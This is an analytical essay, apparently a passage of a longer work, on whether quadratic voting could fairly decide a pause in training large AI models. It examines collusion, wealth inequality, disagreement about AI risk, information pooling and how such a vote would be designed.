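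A campaign organises collusion when it persuades its supporters to buy votes for one another's benefit. It is not collusion if the campaign convinces a citizen that a pause matters more to her than she had thought, and she buys more votes for that reason. Both kinds of campaign might use the same leaflets.

Many employees of an AI company could lose salaries or shares in a pause, so they would have good reason to buy a lot of votes without consulting anyone. The company could also ask them to buy more than they otherwise would, or quietly repay them. Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding to support open-source projects, discusses a smaller case in *WTF is Cluster Matching QF*. Four employees of one company are four real people, but Gitcoin would consider giving their joint support less weight. It calls the line between bad collusion and healthy cooperation "fuzzy and pointless",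 because both have the same effect.

In a vote on the pause, it is useful to distinguish collusion from strong individual interest, because large purchases that reflect employees' own stakes belong in a count of willingness to pay, while the extra votes that come from an agreement count the same gains several times. But no one can tell the two apart from the ballots. A citizen who buys 2.5 votes might have a stake of $250 and be acting alone, or she might have a stake of $50 and be one of five colleagues who count one another's gains.

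To tell these cases apart, an organiser would need independent evidence of either the stakes or the agreement. Salaries and shareholdings would roughly show what an employee stands to lose, but not what she would pay to prevent a disaster. Messages, instructions from managers and reimbursements could prove an agreement, but finding them would mean investigating how citizens organise politically. An AI company or a union would have reason to fear that its opponents were directing the investigation.

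## Wealth inequality and what a dollar measures

Even without collusion or fake identities, the votes a citizen buys reflect how much money she has as well as how much she cares. A rich person and a poor person may want a pause in AI training equally, but to buy the same number of votes, the rich person would give up a few luxuries while the poor person might have to give up heating. The philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher raised this objection to quadratic voting in 2017.

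Let s be a citizen's welfare stake, meaning how much better her life goes if her side wins, and let b be the value to her of one more dollar, in the same units. She will pay until the dollars she gives up matter as much to her as the outcome does, so her willingness to pay is

u = s/b,

as long as the payment is small compared with her wealth. Utilitarians have long assumed that b falls as people get richer. In a simple version, it falls in inverse proportion to wealth, so an extra dollar matters 2.5 times as much to someone with $40,000 as to someone with $100,000. A person who is 2.5 times as rich as her neighbour will then pay 2.5 times as much for the same welfare stake.

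### The pause proposal with unequal wealth

Suppose each of the sixty has $40,000 and each of the forty has $100,000. Then $100 and $250 are both a quarter of one percent of the voter's wealth, and all 100 citizens have the same welfare stake. The sixty therefore have more at stake in total, and the right outcome is for them to win. They win under majority rule but lose under quadratic voting, by 100 votes to 60.

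The table shows how the better outcome depends on the wealth of the forty. Each of the sixty has a welfare stake of 1.

| Wealth of each of the forty, compared with each of the sixty | Welfare stake of each of the forty | Total for the forty | Total for the sixty | Who should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 5 | 200 | 60 | The forty |
| The same | 2.5 | 100 | 60 | The forty |
| 1.67 times as much | 1.5 | 60 | 60 | Either |
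| 2.5 times as much | 1 | 40 | 60 | The sixty |
| 5 times as much | 0.5 | 20 | 60 | The sixty |

Each of the forty would pay $250 and buys 2.5 votes in every row, so nobody can tell from the ballots which row is true. The tipping point also depends on how quickly the value of a dollar falls as wealth rises. If b is inversely proportional to the square root of wealth, the forty have to be about 2.8 times as rich as the sixty before the sixty should win. If b is inversely proportional to the square of wealth, 1.3 times is enough. Laurence and Sher show that no pricing rule that is the same for rich and poor can solve this problem, whether or not the rule is quadratic.

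Wealth inequality does not distort the result if it is the same in both camps. Suppose one person in five on each side is ten times as rich as the rest. Each side's total willingness to pay is then multiplied by 2.8, so the ratio between them stays the same. Laurence and Sher accept that quadratic voting picks the option with more total welfare when rich and poor people have the same distribution of welfare stakes. They object to using it when rich and poor people want different outcomes.

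A defender of willingness to pay could answer that the forty gain enough to compensate the sixty. Laurence and Sher reply that we should judge a decision by the payments that will actually accompany it. Quadratic voting would not produce the compensation even if a second ballot asked whether the forty should pay the sixty $8,000. The forty would pay up to $8,000 to avoid the transfer and the sixty would pay up to the same amount to get it, so the vote would be tied.

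Redistribution can also change which option has the larger total willingness to pay, even if nobody changes her mind about the pause. If the government divided the citizens' $6.4 million equally, everyone would have $64,000 and would pay $160 to win. The sixty would then be willing to pay $9,600 in total, compared with $6,400 for the other forty.

### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to accept it

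The formula fails when people's lives are at stake, because the sums are no longer small compared with their wealth. A person can pay at most what she owns to remove a risk of death, but she can demand any amount to accept one.

Suppose that living with wealth w has a utility of ln(w/1,000) and that death has a utility of zero. The utility of an extra dollar is again inversely proportional to wealth. For a citizen with $100,000, the two measures are as follows.

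| Risk of death | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $459 | $462 |
| 1% | $4,501 | $4,762 |
| 10% | $36,904 | $66,810 |
| 50% | $90,000 | $9.9 million |
| 100% | $99,000 | No sum is enough |

The difference can decide a vote on a pause. Suppose that without a pause, each of the forty faces a 10 percent risk of death, while each of the sixty faces no such risk and becomes $30,000 richer. The forty would pay a total of $1.48 million for a pause, less than the $1.8 million it would cost the sixty. But they would demand $2.67 million to give up a pause already in force, more than the sixty would offer. Whichever policy was already in place would therefore remain. To choose between the two measures, a society has to decide whether developers have a right to train models or other people have a right not to bear the risk.

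Under quadratic voting, someone who spends a few dollars on votes uses very little of her wealth, so she buys them in proportion to s/b rather than the lower figure, even though both sides pay. That ratio is about $46,000 for the 10 percent risk and about $460,000 for certain death, and the second amount is more than four times everything she owns.

The number of votes she buys still depends heavily on her wealth. For someone with $10,000 who faces certain death, s/b is about $23,000, so she buys a twentieth as many votes to save her life. Posner and Weyl acknowledge that cost-benefit analysis has the same problem in principle, since rich people will pay more for safety, but they add that government agencies avoid it by using one value for every life. The organiser of a quadratic vote cannot do this, because each voter in effect sets the value through her own purchases.

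### The defence of selling votes

Posner and Weyl argue that the rich could not use quadratic voting simply to take money from the poor. They imagine a scheme that takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives $50 to each person in the richest 1 percent. The total gains equal the total losses, so if people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, the result is a tie, and any administrative cost would defeat the plan.

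However, the same arithmetic blocks transfers from rich to poor. Laurence and Sher add that a policy with a small overall gain can also involve a large transfer. A policy that costs each of the sixty $100 and gives each of the forty $151 passes, even though its net gain is only $40.

Posner and Weyl also argue that the squared price limits how much influence very rich people can buy. If 1,000 poor people buy one vote each for $1, a rich person has to spend more than $1 million to outvote them. The Italian politician Silvio Berlusconi could have bought 50,000 votes with €2.5 billion, about half his fortune. That is less than 0.2 percent of the votes cast in a general election.

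These examples assume that ordinary voters buy about one vote each. In the earlier electorate of 10,000 with a clear favourite, someone with a $250 stake bought an eightieth of a vote. 1,000 such people would have 12.5 votes in total, and one opponent could match them for $156.

The square keeps votes proportional to willingness to pay, so it does not reduce the advantage of wealth in the way the examples suggest. If b is inversely proportional to wealth, then for the same welfare stake, willingness to pay is proportional to wealth, and someone 100 times as rich as her neighbour buys 100 times as many votes. If each person in the richest 1 percent is 100 times as rich as each person outside it, and everyone else disagrees with them just as strongly, the richest 1 percent win by 100 votes to 99.

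Another part of the defence is that the refund compensates poorer voters. Rich voters pay for their influence, and poorer voters receive money they may value more than a say in the decision. But the sums are small even in Posner and Weyl's own example, in which Bruce loses $800 from a project and Carla loses $400. After paying for their votes and collecting their refunds, Bruce has $12 and Carla has $24 to offset those losses.

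In the pause proposal, the payments and refunds move about $127 from the forty to the sixty. If the forty are 2.5 times as rich, this transfer offsets about 4 percent of the welfare lost by choosing the wrong option. The refund is smaller still in a large electorate. Even in the evenly matched vote among 10,000 people, someone with a $250 stake spent only 62 cents.

Posner and Weyl's most persuasive point is that rich people already have more political influence. They can lobby, advertise and donate to campaigns, and Posner and Weyl attribute Berlusconi's half a dozen election victories mainly to his wealth. Under majority rule, the forty could win by persuading 11 of the sixty to change sides, and the outcome matters enough to them to justify spending about $900 on each. Under quadratic voting, they win by spending $250 in total. Selling votes would therefore make victory cheaper for the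 forty, unless they could persuade people for less than about $23 each.

Posner and Weyl expect quadratic voting to weaken the older forms of influence, because campaigns would no longer gain much by targeting people who hardly care. They are probably right about the targets, since persuading one of the forty that her stake is twice as large adds 2.5 votes, while persuading one of the sixty to lose interest removes only one. But campaigns might then spend the same money on people who care more.

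They also point out that rich people are often on both sides of an issue, as when American billionaires fought each other over California energy policy. But their footnote also cites research finding that the wealthiest Americans tend to agree with one another.

Weyl also argues that if a government has already set its taxes as well as it can, taking another dollar from the rich to help the poor brings no overall gain, because people then have less reason to earn and the government collects less. He concludes that a dollar is then equally valuable to society whoever holds it, so total willingness to pay is the right measure. Laurence and Sher doubt that any country's taxes are close to this ideal. They also doubt that the argument works for decisions with large effects, and a pause in AI training could well be such a decision.

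### Should people be able to buy more say?

Laurence and Sher have another objection, which applies even when quadratic voting produces good decisions. They think a government should consult its citizens on major public decisions and give them an equal opportunity to influence the result. Quadratic voting would meet this standard if everyone were equally rich. Ann might buy more votes than Bob because she cared more, but Bob could have bought as many at the same sacrifice.

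Quadratic voting fails the standard when wealth is unequal. If the poor could not afford any votes, the result would be the same as if only the rich were allowed to vote. Laurence and Sher see ordinary inequality as a milder form of the same wrong. They compare citizens to two people who own something together, where caring about it more doesn't entitle one owner to the other's share.

Majority rule can also leave a permanent minority with little influence. Laurence and Sher accept this but argue that when a society chooses majority rule, nobody knows which groups will become permanent minorities. If a society sells votes, the poor know from the start that they will have less say.

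Marginal Revolution's *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015) welcomes the squared price as a new idea in economics but considers efficiency too narrow a standard for judging political processes. Ober's *Equality, legitimacy, interests, and preferences* (2017) approaches quadratic voting through the history of Greek democracy. According to his opponents, Ober has two main objections. The first is that all citizens have the same interest in subjects such as national defence, which leaves no differences in intensity to measure. The second is that quadratic voting denies citizens equal respect and could lead to civil strife.

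Weyl and his co-author replied that people's interests are never quite identical, even in defence, because they disagree about violence, property and how threatening other countries are. They noted that formally equal rules, such as "separate but equal", have often produced very unequal results. They also argued that quadratic voting gives people more freedom, quoting the economist Albert Hirschman's remark that one person, one vote sets both a maximum and a minimum on each person's share in public decisions.

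The freedom to spend money on votes is worth less to people who have little money, which weakens the point about freedom. The two defenders conceded that most people do not find their arguments about wealth persuasive. They suggested selling votes on local public goods or zoning, even if not on constitutional design or redistribution. A national decision about the pace of AI seems closer to the last two.

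### Three repairs

Posner and Weyl suggest charging richer people more for votes. Suppose v votes cost the usual v² dollars times the buyer's wealth divided by $40,000. If the forty have $100,000 each, their first vote costs $2.50 instead of $1. Each buys one vote, and they lose 60 to 40, as they should. If everyone has $40,000, the forty pay the usual price and win 100 to 60, which is also right. Laurence and Sher prove that only a price proportional to v²/b reliably selects the option with more total welfare.

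But to set that price, the organiser has to know b for every voter. Posner and Weyl would use taxable income, which can be a poor guide to wealth. Someone with a modest salary and $4 million in shares would pay the same price as a colleague with the same salary and $40,000 in savings, and would buy about 100 times as many votes for the same welfare stake.

Even perfect financial records would not be enough to set the right price because, as Laurence and Sher point out, how much a dollar is worth to a rich person compared with a poor one is partly a moral judgment. If b falls with the square of wealth, a price proportional to wealth is too low for the forty, who would win by 100 votes to 60 even if each had the same welfare stake as each of the sixty. If b falls only with the square root of wealth, the price is too high. If each of the forty then cared twice as much as each of the sixty, the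 forty would deserve to win but would lose by 60 votes to 51.

Charging richer voters more per vote also gives them a reason to pay poorer neighbours to buy votes on their behalf. Laurence and Sher expect many people to find any wealth test for voting offensive, even one that favours the poor.

An organiser could instead charge everyone the same price and give more weight to votes from poorer people. The correct weight is the square root of b, about 0.63 for the forty. Each of them then buys 1.58 votes, which together count as one. Multiplying each vote by b itself corrects too much, because people also buy fewer votes when each vote counts for less. At a weight of 0.4, each of the forty buys one vote instead of 2.5, and their side ends up with 16 votes when it should have 40. These welfare weights have the same effect as adjusted prices, so the organiser needs the same information to set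 them.

The remaining fix is to replace dollars with equal budgets of voice credits, as Lalley and Weyl describe in their 2018 paper *Quadratic Voting*. This removes the direct effect of wealth but also hides differences in how much people care overall.

In the earlier example with four equally important questions, the forty lose the vote on the pause by 300 to 200, whether they are 2.5 times as rich as the sixty or care 2.5 times as much about every question.

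| Rule | Winner if the forty are 2.5 times as rich | Winner if the forty care 2.5 times as much | What the organiser has to know about voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dollar price for everyone | The forty (wrong) | The forty (right) | Nothing |
| Prices or weights adjusted for wealth | The sixty (right) | The forty (right) | Their wealth, and how the value of a dollar falls |
| Equal credits, four equally important questions | The sixty (right) | The sixty (wrong) | Nothing |
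| Majority rule | The sixty (right) | The sixty (wrong) | Nothing |

Laurence and Sher still consider credits promising on ethical grounds. If citizens jointly own all public decisions, they can trade influence over one decision for influence over another without reducing anyone's share.

### When the decision changes who is rich

Adjusted prices and weights are based on people's wealth before the vote. But faster AI could make some people much richer and others poorer, so the choice of pace may change how much influence people can buy later.

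Suppose all 100 citizens start with $40,000 and have the same welfare stake in the pause, apart from its effect on their finances. Each would pay $100 to win, so the sixty lead by $6,000 to $4,000. The forty own shares in AI companies. Each year of unrestricted training raises their wealth by 25 percent and lowers the wealth of the sixty by 5 percent.

| | Wealth of each of the forty | Wealth of each of the sixty | Total the forty would pay | Total the sixty would pay |
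|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $40,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| After one year | $50,000 | $38,000 | $5,000 | $5,700 |
| After two years | $62,500 | $36,100 | $6,250 | $5,415 |

If the vote takes place after two years, the other side wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. This could happen sooner if investors expect no pause and bid the shares up until each of the forty already has $62,500 on the day of the vote. The forty would then win by $6,250 to $6,000. Part of their voting power would come from investors' confidence that training will continue. They would also have a direct financial reason to oppose a pause, since it could reduce the value of their shares.

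The effect would reverse if faster AI mainly benefited poorer people, for instance by making medical care or legal advice much cheaper. An organiser could limit the effect in either direction by basing prices on people's wealth before the AI gains began. But some people, such as a worker who has since lost her job, would then pay prices that no longer fit their circumstances.

Citizens could also vote on sharing the gains before they know who will receive them. Posner and Weyl argue that people who do not know whether they will end up rich or poor will support redistribution as insurance. Suppose each citizen expects a 40 percent chance of having $62,500 after two years and a 60 percent chance of having $36,100. Equal sharing would guarantee everyone $46,660, the same amount on average with much less risk. If sharing did not reduce the total, everyone who values an extra dollar less as they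 get richer would vote for it.

Laurence and Sher reply that majority rule works equally well when everyone agrees, and that in reality people face different risks and already know a good deal about their prospects. Once citizens know who owns the shares, the forty would each lose $15,840 from equal sharing and the sixty would each gain $10,560. Each side would have $633,600 at stake in total, so quadratic voting would end in a tie.

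## When voters disagree about the risk itself

A citizen may buy many votes because she is rich, because she cares a great deal, or because she believes something that her neighbours don't. The value she places on a pause in AI training depends on how bad she thinks a catastrophe would be and how much she thinks the pause would reduce its probability, but her ballot shows only the product of the two.

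Suppose Ann and Bo each value averting a catastrophe at $10,000, and a pause would cost each of them $50. Ann thinks the pause would cut the risk by 2 percentage points. That is worth $200 to her, so she would pay up to $150 to get the pause. Bo thinks it would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, which is worth $10, so he would pay up to $40 to avoid it. Ann would therefore pay $110 more to get the pause than Bo would pay to avoid it.

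But Ann and Bo care equally about the same catastrophe. If Bo is right about the risk, the pause makes each of them $40 worse off, and if Ann is right, it makes each of them $150 better off. Their interests don't conflict, so quadratic voting has treated a disagreement about facts as a difference in how strongly they care.

The pause is good for both voters if it cuts the risk by more than 0.5 points. Adding up their willingness to pay amounts to averaging their beliefs. If the pause cut the risk by their average estimate of 1.05 points, it would be worth $55 to each of them after costs, or $110 in total. This is a reasonable way to settle the dispute only if the average is a good estimate.

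### Two explanations for the same ballots

If the forty in the pause proposal are the worried voters, either column of this table could explain their votes.

| | They differ in values | They differ in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Value of averting a catastrophe to each of the forty | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of averting a catastrophe to each of the sixty | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Cut in risk that the forty expect | 1 point | 4 points |
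| Cut in risk that the sixty expect | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Cost of the pause to each citizen | $150 | $150 |
| Stake of each of the forty | $250 for the pause | $250 for the pause |
| Stake of each of the sixty | $100 against it | $100 against it |

If the citizens differ only in values and are right about the risk, the pause is efficient and the forty should win. If they differ only in beliefs, all 100 gain or lose together. The pause is worth $25,000 to them in total if the forty are right, and costs them $10,000 if the sixty are right.

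The forty could also be eager voters with an unusual belief. Suppose everyone expects a pause to bring $100 worth of safety, and everyone values getting a new treatment this year at $3,500. If the forty think there is a 10 percent chance that the pause would keep them from getting the treatment this year, and the sixty think there is none, the forty again expect a net loss of $250 from the pause and the sixty expect a gain of $100.

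### How far apart the estimates are

When people differ only in beliefs, majority rule follows the median estimate of the risk and quadratic voting follows the mean. Efficiency depends on the mean of people's true stakes, but their mean guess about a fact may be further from the truth than their median guess.

Small risks make this more likely, because people can overstate them by much more than they can understate them. If the pause would really cut the risk by 0.1 points, someone who believes the cut would be 10 points would pay $950 for the pause and outweigh 23 people like Bo, who have the number right. Giving one person that much weight would be valuable if their extreme estimate were right.

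*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a 2023 survey question that asked AI researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Suppose they had Ann and Bo's values and expected a pause to remove a twentieth of the risk. The pause would be worth $25 at the median estimate, less than its $50 cost, and $81 at the mean. The researchers would reject it under majority rule and adopt it under quadratic voting.

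Computer scientists' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (Roman Yampolskiy), according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The survey also found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety research. Some of the spread may come from wording. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many experts give no time frame, and "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

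There is less evidence about the public's estimates. Kestin and Soares surveyed people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median estimate among the 89 who completed both surveys was between 40 and 60 percent. These people had chosen to attend, and they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers are weak evidence of what a national electorate believes. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but a voter could agree with that whether she put the risk at 1 percent or 90 percent.

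### When a crowd gets the facts right

Votes can also combine what people know. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time with 101 voters and 99.9 percent of the time with 1,001.

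Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the two assumptions are hard to defend together. People who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Analysts can allow for this by considering one question at a time, with its evidence fixed, but on some questions the evidence misleads most people. Suppose each voter has a 70 percent chance of being right on four questions out of five and a 30 percent chance on the fifth. A very large electorate will almost certainly be right on the four and wrong on the fifth. Averaged over all five questions, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy never exceeds 80 percent. A vote count does not show whether AI risk is one of the questions on which the evidence misleads most people.

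In this theory, the best weight for a voter's opinion depends on how reliable she is, not on how much she has at stake. If voters' errors are independent, someone who is right with probability p should get a weight proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). A person who is right 90 percent of the time should count about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60 percent of the time.

Quadratic voting can come fairly close to this. Suppose two voters have the same amount to gain or lose, and each knows how reliable her judgment is. If one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, their expected stakes are 80 percent and 20 percent of the full amount, so the first buys four times as many votes. But a voter who feels 90 percent sure and is right only 60 percent of the time buys four times as many votes as she should.

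### Voters with both information and interests

Citizens voting on a pause would have different interests as well as different information. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, analysed majority voting in this situation. As the electorate grows, the share of voters who use their private information falls toward zero, because most people's interests settle their vote whatever they have learned. Yet the result is the same as if all voters shared their information. Voters who are nearly indifferent still vote according to what they have learned, and even a tiny share of a large electorate is many people.

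That result generally fails if nobody knows how preferences are distributed, which is likely in a vote on AI. Pooling is also harder when evidence is weak or when groups with opposed preferences are nearly equal in size, according to *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024).

Even people who all want the same thing can vote for the wrong option. Suppose everyone would want a pause if AI models were dangerous and nobody would want one if they were safe. Suppose also that 45 percent of citizens see warning signs when the models are dangerous and 20 percent see them when the models are safe. If people vote on what they have seen, they reject the pause in both cases, even though anyone who knew these two percentages could tell from the vote whether the models were dangerous. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) describes a mechanism for such cases that collects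 voters' private signals and selects the option the majority would favour in light of them. In their model, no group of voters can gain by misreporting.

Weyl gives an example in which quadratic voting pools information and majority rule does not. In a version with dollars, a pause is worth $100 to everyone if the models are dangerous and costs everyone $100 if they are safe. Half the citizens also have a personal reason, worth another $100, to favour the pause, and the other half have an equally strong reason to oppose it. Each citizen sees a signal about the danger that is right 60 percent of the time.

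A citizen with a personal reason to favour the pause gains $200 from it if the models are dangerous and loses nothing if they are safe, so she votes for it regardless of her signal. Her opponents likewise always vote against it, so majority rule is no better than a coin toss.

Under quadratic voting, a signal of danger changes how many votes people buy by raising a supporter's expected stake from $80 to $120 and lowering an opponent's from $120 to $80. If the models are dangerous, more people see that signal, and the average stake is $4 in favour of the pause. In an electorate of 10,000, this adds up to $40,000, about four times the typical variation due to chance, so the pause almost always wins when the models are dangerous.

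This calculation assumes that people take their signals at face value. In Weyl's model, voters also consider what others' votes would reveal if the race were close, so they give their own signals less weight as the electorate grows. He finds that the correct side's lead still grows relative to chance variation, but only in proportion to the sixth root of the number of voters, so doubling that ratio requires 64 times as many people.

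Weyl offers this as an example rather than a general theorem. He conjectures how people would behave in equilibrium and says that the general model "has proved challenging to analyze." His reasoning is also loose in that he lets the shared value of the decision be one of only two numbers, but then treats it as following a bell curve and possibly lying close to zero.

### Errors and the reward for avoiding them

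Independent mistakes largely cancel out in a big electorate. If 10,000 people misjudge the effect of a pause by about 2 percentage points each, in random directions, their average is off by about 0.02 points. But if a film or a news story leads everyone to overestimate the effect by half a point, the average is off by half a point, however many people vote. If each person values averting a catastrophe at $10,000, that error adds $50 to each person's stake, as much as the pause costs Ann or Bo.

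Voters have little reason to correct their mistakes. In the evenly matched electorate of 10,000, a citizen with a $250 stake bought about 0.8 of a vote. Suppose careful reading would have shown her that the pause would cost her $100. She would then have bought about 0.3 of a vote for the other side. With squared prices, her loss from voting on the wrong belief is the square of the difference between the two purchases, or about $1.20. In the electorate with a clear favourite, the loss is about three hundredths of a cent. Her mistake may also harm the other 9,999 people, but she doesn't pay for that. People have no better reason to study the question under majority rule.

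Experience may not correct them either. If the country pauses and no catastrophe follows, Ann can say the pause worked and Bo can say it was unnecessary.

### Gains that rest on incompatible beliefs

Economists usually assume that a society should do something if everyone wants it, which they call the Pareto principle. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) challenges this with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. Both want to fight because each thinks he has at least an 85 percent chance of winning.

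If each man is 85 percent confident of winning, each expects to gain 0.1, so the sum of their expected gains is positive. But one will win 1 and the other will lose 5, for a total of −4 however the duel ends. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, because the agreement depends on contradictory beliefs. They do not claim that this proves the duel should be forbidden.

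Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life and would welcome that. Others want to preserve it and expect the bridge to have little effect on it. Mongin argues that their unanimous support gives no reason either to build the bridge or to reject it. He adds that in politics the real issue is "spurious majority".

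A vote on a one-year AI pause could produce a majority whose members disagree about what the pause would do. Some citizens might support it because they expect it to become permanent, while others support it because they expect it to prevent stricter rules later. Adding up their willingness to pay would then count two gains that can't both happen.

The disagreement between Ann and Bo is less troubling than the duel, because they could share a belief under which both would gain from the pause. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) give weight to a unanimous choice only if some shared belief would justify it for everyone. They reason that trade based on different tastes is generally desirable, since tastes can't be wrong, but trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken.

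Suppose Ann pays Bo $60 to accept the pause. She then expects to gain $90 and he expects to gain $20. The deal passes the test because both would expect to gain if they both believed that the pause cuts the risk by more than 1.1 points. The duel fails it. But passing doesn't show that the shared belief is true. If Bo is right, he gains $20 and Ann loses $100.

Gilboa and his co-authors (2004) recommend applying the Pareto principle only where people agree on the probabilities. They prove that society should then take one weighted sum of people's values and another of their beliefs. Doing so can reverse the result of a quadratic vote.

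Suppose a pause would cost two citizens $175 each. One values averting a catastrophe at $20,000 and thinks the pause would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, a benefit of $400, so she would pay up to $225 for it. The other values averting a catastrophe at $10,000 but thinks the pause would have no effect, so he would pay up to $175 to avoid it. The pause wins by $50 if we add up their willingness to pay. If we instead give their beliefs equal weight, the average estimate is a 1-point cut in risk. Applied to their combined value of $30,000, that makes the pause worth $300, less than its total cost of $350. The pause wins under willingness to pay only because the person with the larger estimate also places a higher value on averting a catastrophe.

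The theorem does not determine the weights. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a related condition that also limits society to weighted averages of individual beliefs. In Ann and Bo's case, the pause is worthwhile if Ann's belief gets more than 21 percent of the weight, but there is no mathematical reason to choose 21 percent or any other figure.

### Talking before the vote

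If people disagree because they have seen different evidence, they could share it before voting. Mongin illustrates the benefit with an urn that contains mostly black balls. Two people each draw a ball in private, put it back and estimate the chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them. If one ball in ten is white, someone who draws a white ball puts that chance at 10 percent, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both give this answer, an observer can tell that both drew white balls and that the number is certainly even. Averaging their answers would still give 10 percent. If they tell each other their answers, they can each work out that the number is even too.

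Dietrich and Spiekermann likewise expect good deliberation to make voters more reliable, but it can also lead them to make the same mistakes. They describe a model in which some voters adopt an opinion leader's view. If each voter would otherwise be right with probability p, a large majority can still overcome the leader's errors as long as fewer than 1 − 1/(2p) of the voters follow him. When p is 55 percent, the limit is only 9 percent of the electorate.

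Over one evening at the Harvard event, the audience's mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, gave a 13-minute talk, and then Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

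If those people had Ann and Bo's values and expected a pause to remove a twentieth of the risk, the event would have added about $32 to the average stake. Kestin and Soares also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and interpret this as a sign that those people had updated their beliefs. Effective persuasion would produce the same pattern whether or not the new estimates were more accurate. An organiser who required citizens to deliberate before a vote could therefore influence the result by choosing the speakers.

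### Voting on values and leaving the probabilities to experts

Citizens could instead decide how large a cut in risk would justify a pause, while a panel of experts estimates how large the cut would be. Ann and Bo would both set the threshold at 0.5 points, even though they disagree about AI. The pause would go ahead only if the panel's estimate was higher.

Voters' beliefs about the risk may still affect how they vote on the threshold. If Ann expects the panel to say 0.3 points but is sure the true figure is 2, she has reason to vote for a threshold below 0.3. If Bo expects the panel to exaggerate, he has reason to vote for a high one. To prevent this, citizens would have to trust the panel or set the threshold before they could guess its estimate.

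The separation also conflicts with the ordinary Pareto principle. In 1979 Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that no reasonable rule can combine beliefs and values separately and still respect every unanimous preference, unless one person's views decide. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would not require a rule to respect unanimity that depends on contradictory beliefs. Their weaker principle also has a problem, since people may agree on a probability only because each has a different piece of the evidence, as in Mongin's urn. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this as "complementary ignorance". For example, two safety teams might each find a different one of two rare faults that are dangerous only together. If both teams report a low risk, a government that averages their reports will miss the danger.

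A prediction market could reward accurate forecasts of many AI developments, but it could not pay anyone who correctly predicted human extinction. Estimates of that risk would have to come from experts' judgment, and somebody would have to choose the experts and decide how to combine their answers. If the panel were the researchers from the 2023 survey, and a pause removed a twentieth of the risk, the pause would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points using their median estimate and by 0.81 using their mean. The official who chose between the median and the mean would therefore decide whether the pause met Ann and Bo's threshold.

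## Putting the pace of AI to an intensity-weighted vote

Before holding such a vote, a country would have to decide what to ask, who may answer, whether voters buy votes with dollars or credits, and who must obey the result. Any of these choices could change which side wins.

### What the organiser has to settle

A ballot on a one-year pause in training the largest AI models would have to define "largest" and set a start date. It might also set conditions for ending the pause early. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) calls the instructions that set a decision's scope its remit, and mentions rules that bind for only two years or only until a model passes a particular benchmark. If a pause ended once developers passed a safety test, voters who wanted fast progress but expected developers to pass within a month would have little to lose and would buy few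 votes against it.

Ovadya and colleagues leave open whether the electorate should be local, national or global. Their examples mostly give the decision to a representative group of citizens chosen by lot. A panel of 100 could spend days studying AI, which few voters in a national referendum would do, but a handful of colluders could also swing its decision more easily than a referendum's.

Paying for votes in dollars gives rich voters an advantage. Giving everyone equal credits reveals intensity only if the ballot has other questions to spend them on. Dollars also threaten the secret ballot. Hylland and Zeckhauser refused to let people's taxes depend on their votes, partly because voters would have to sign their ballots and show them to the tax collector.

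The organiser also has to say how far the result binds the company or regulator. Ovadya and colleagues rank the possibilities from Level 0, where the authority decides alone, to Level 5. At Level 1, the authority consults the public but may ignore the answer. At Level 2, it carries out the public's decision unless it uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto it, and at Level 3, it cannot veto a feasible decision. At higher levels, the authority also gives up control over when and how the public decides.

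People buy fewer votes if they doubt that the result will count. If everyone voting on the pause proposal expects a 50 percent chance of a veto, everyone buys half as many votes and the forty still win. But if only the forty expect this, each buys 1.25 votes instead of 2.5, and they lose 60 votes to 50. If the forty are the worried voters, an AI company could cause this by hinting that it would ignore a pause.

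### Choosing a number of years

A yes-or-no vote on a one-year pause does not show whether people would prefer six months or five years. The organiser could instead offer a menu of delays and use the quadratic rule that *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) proposes for votes with several options. But whoever writes the menu can leave out the best delay.

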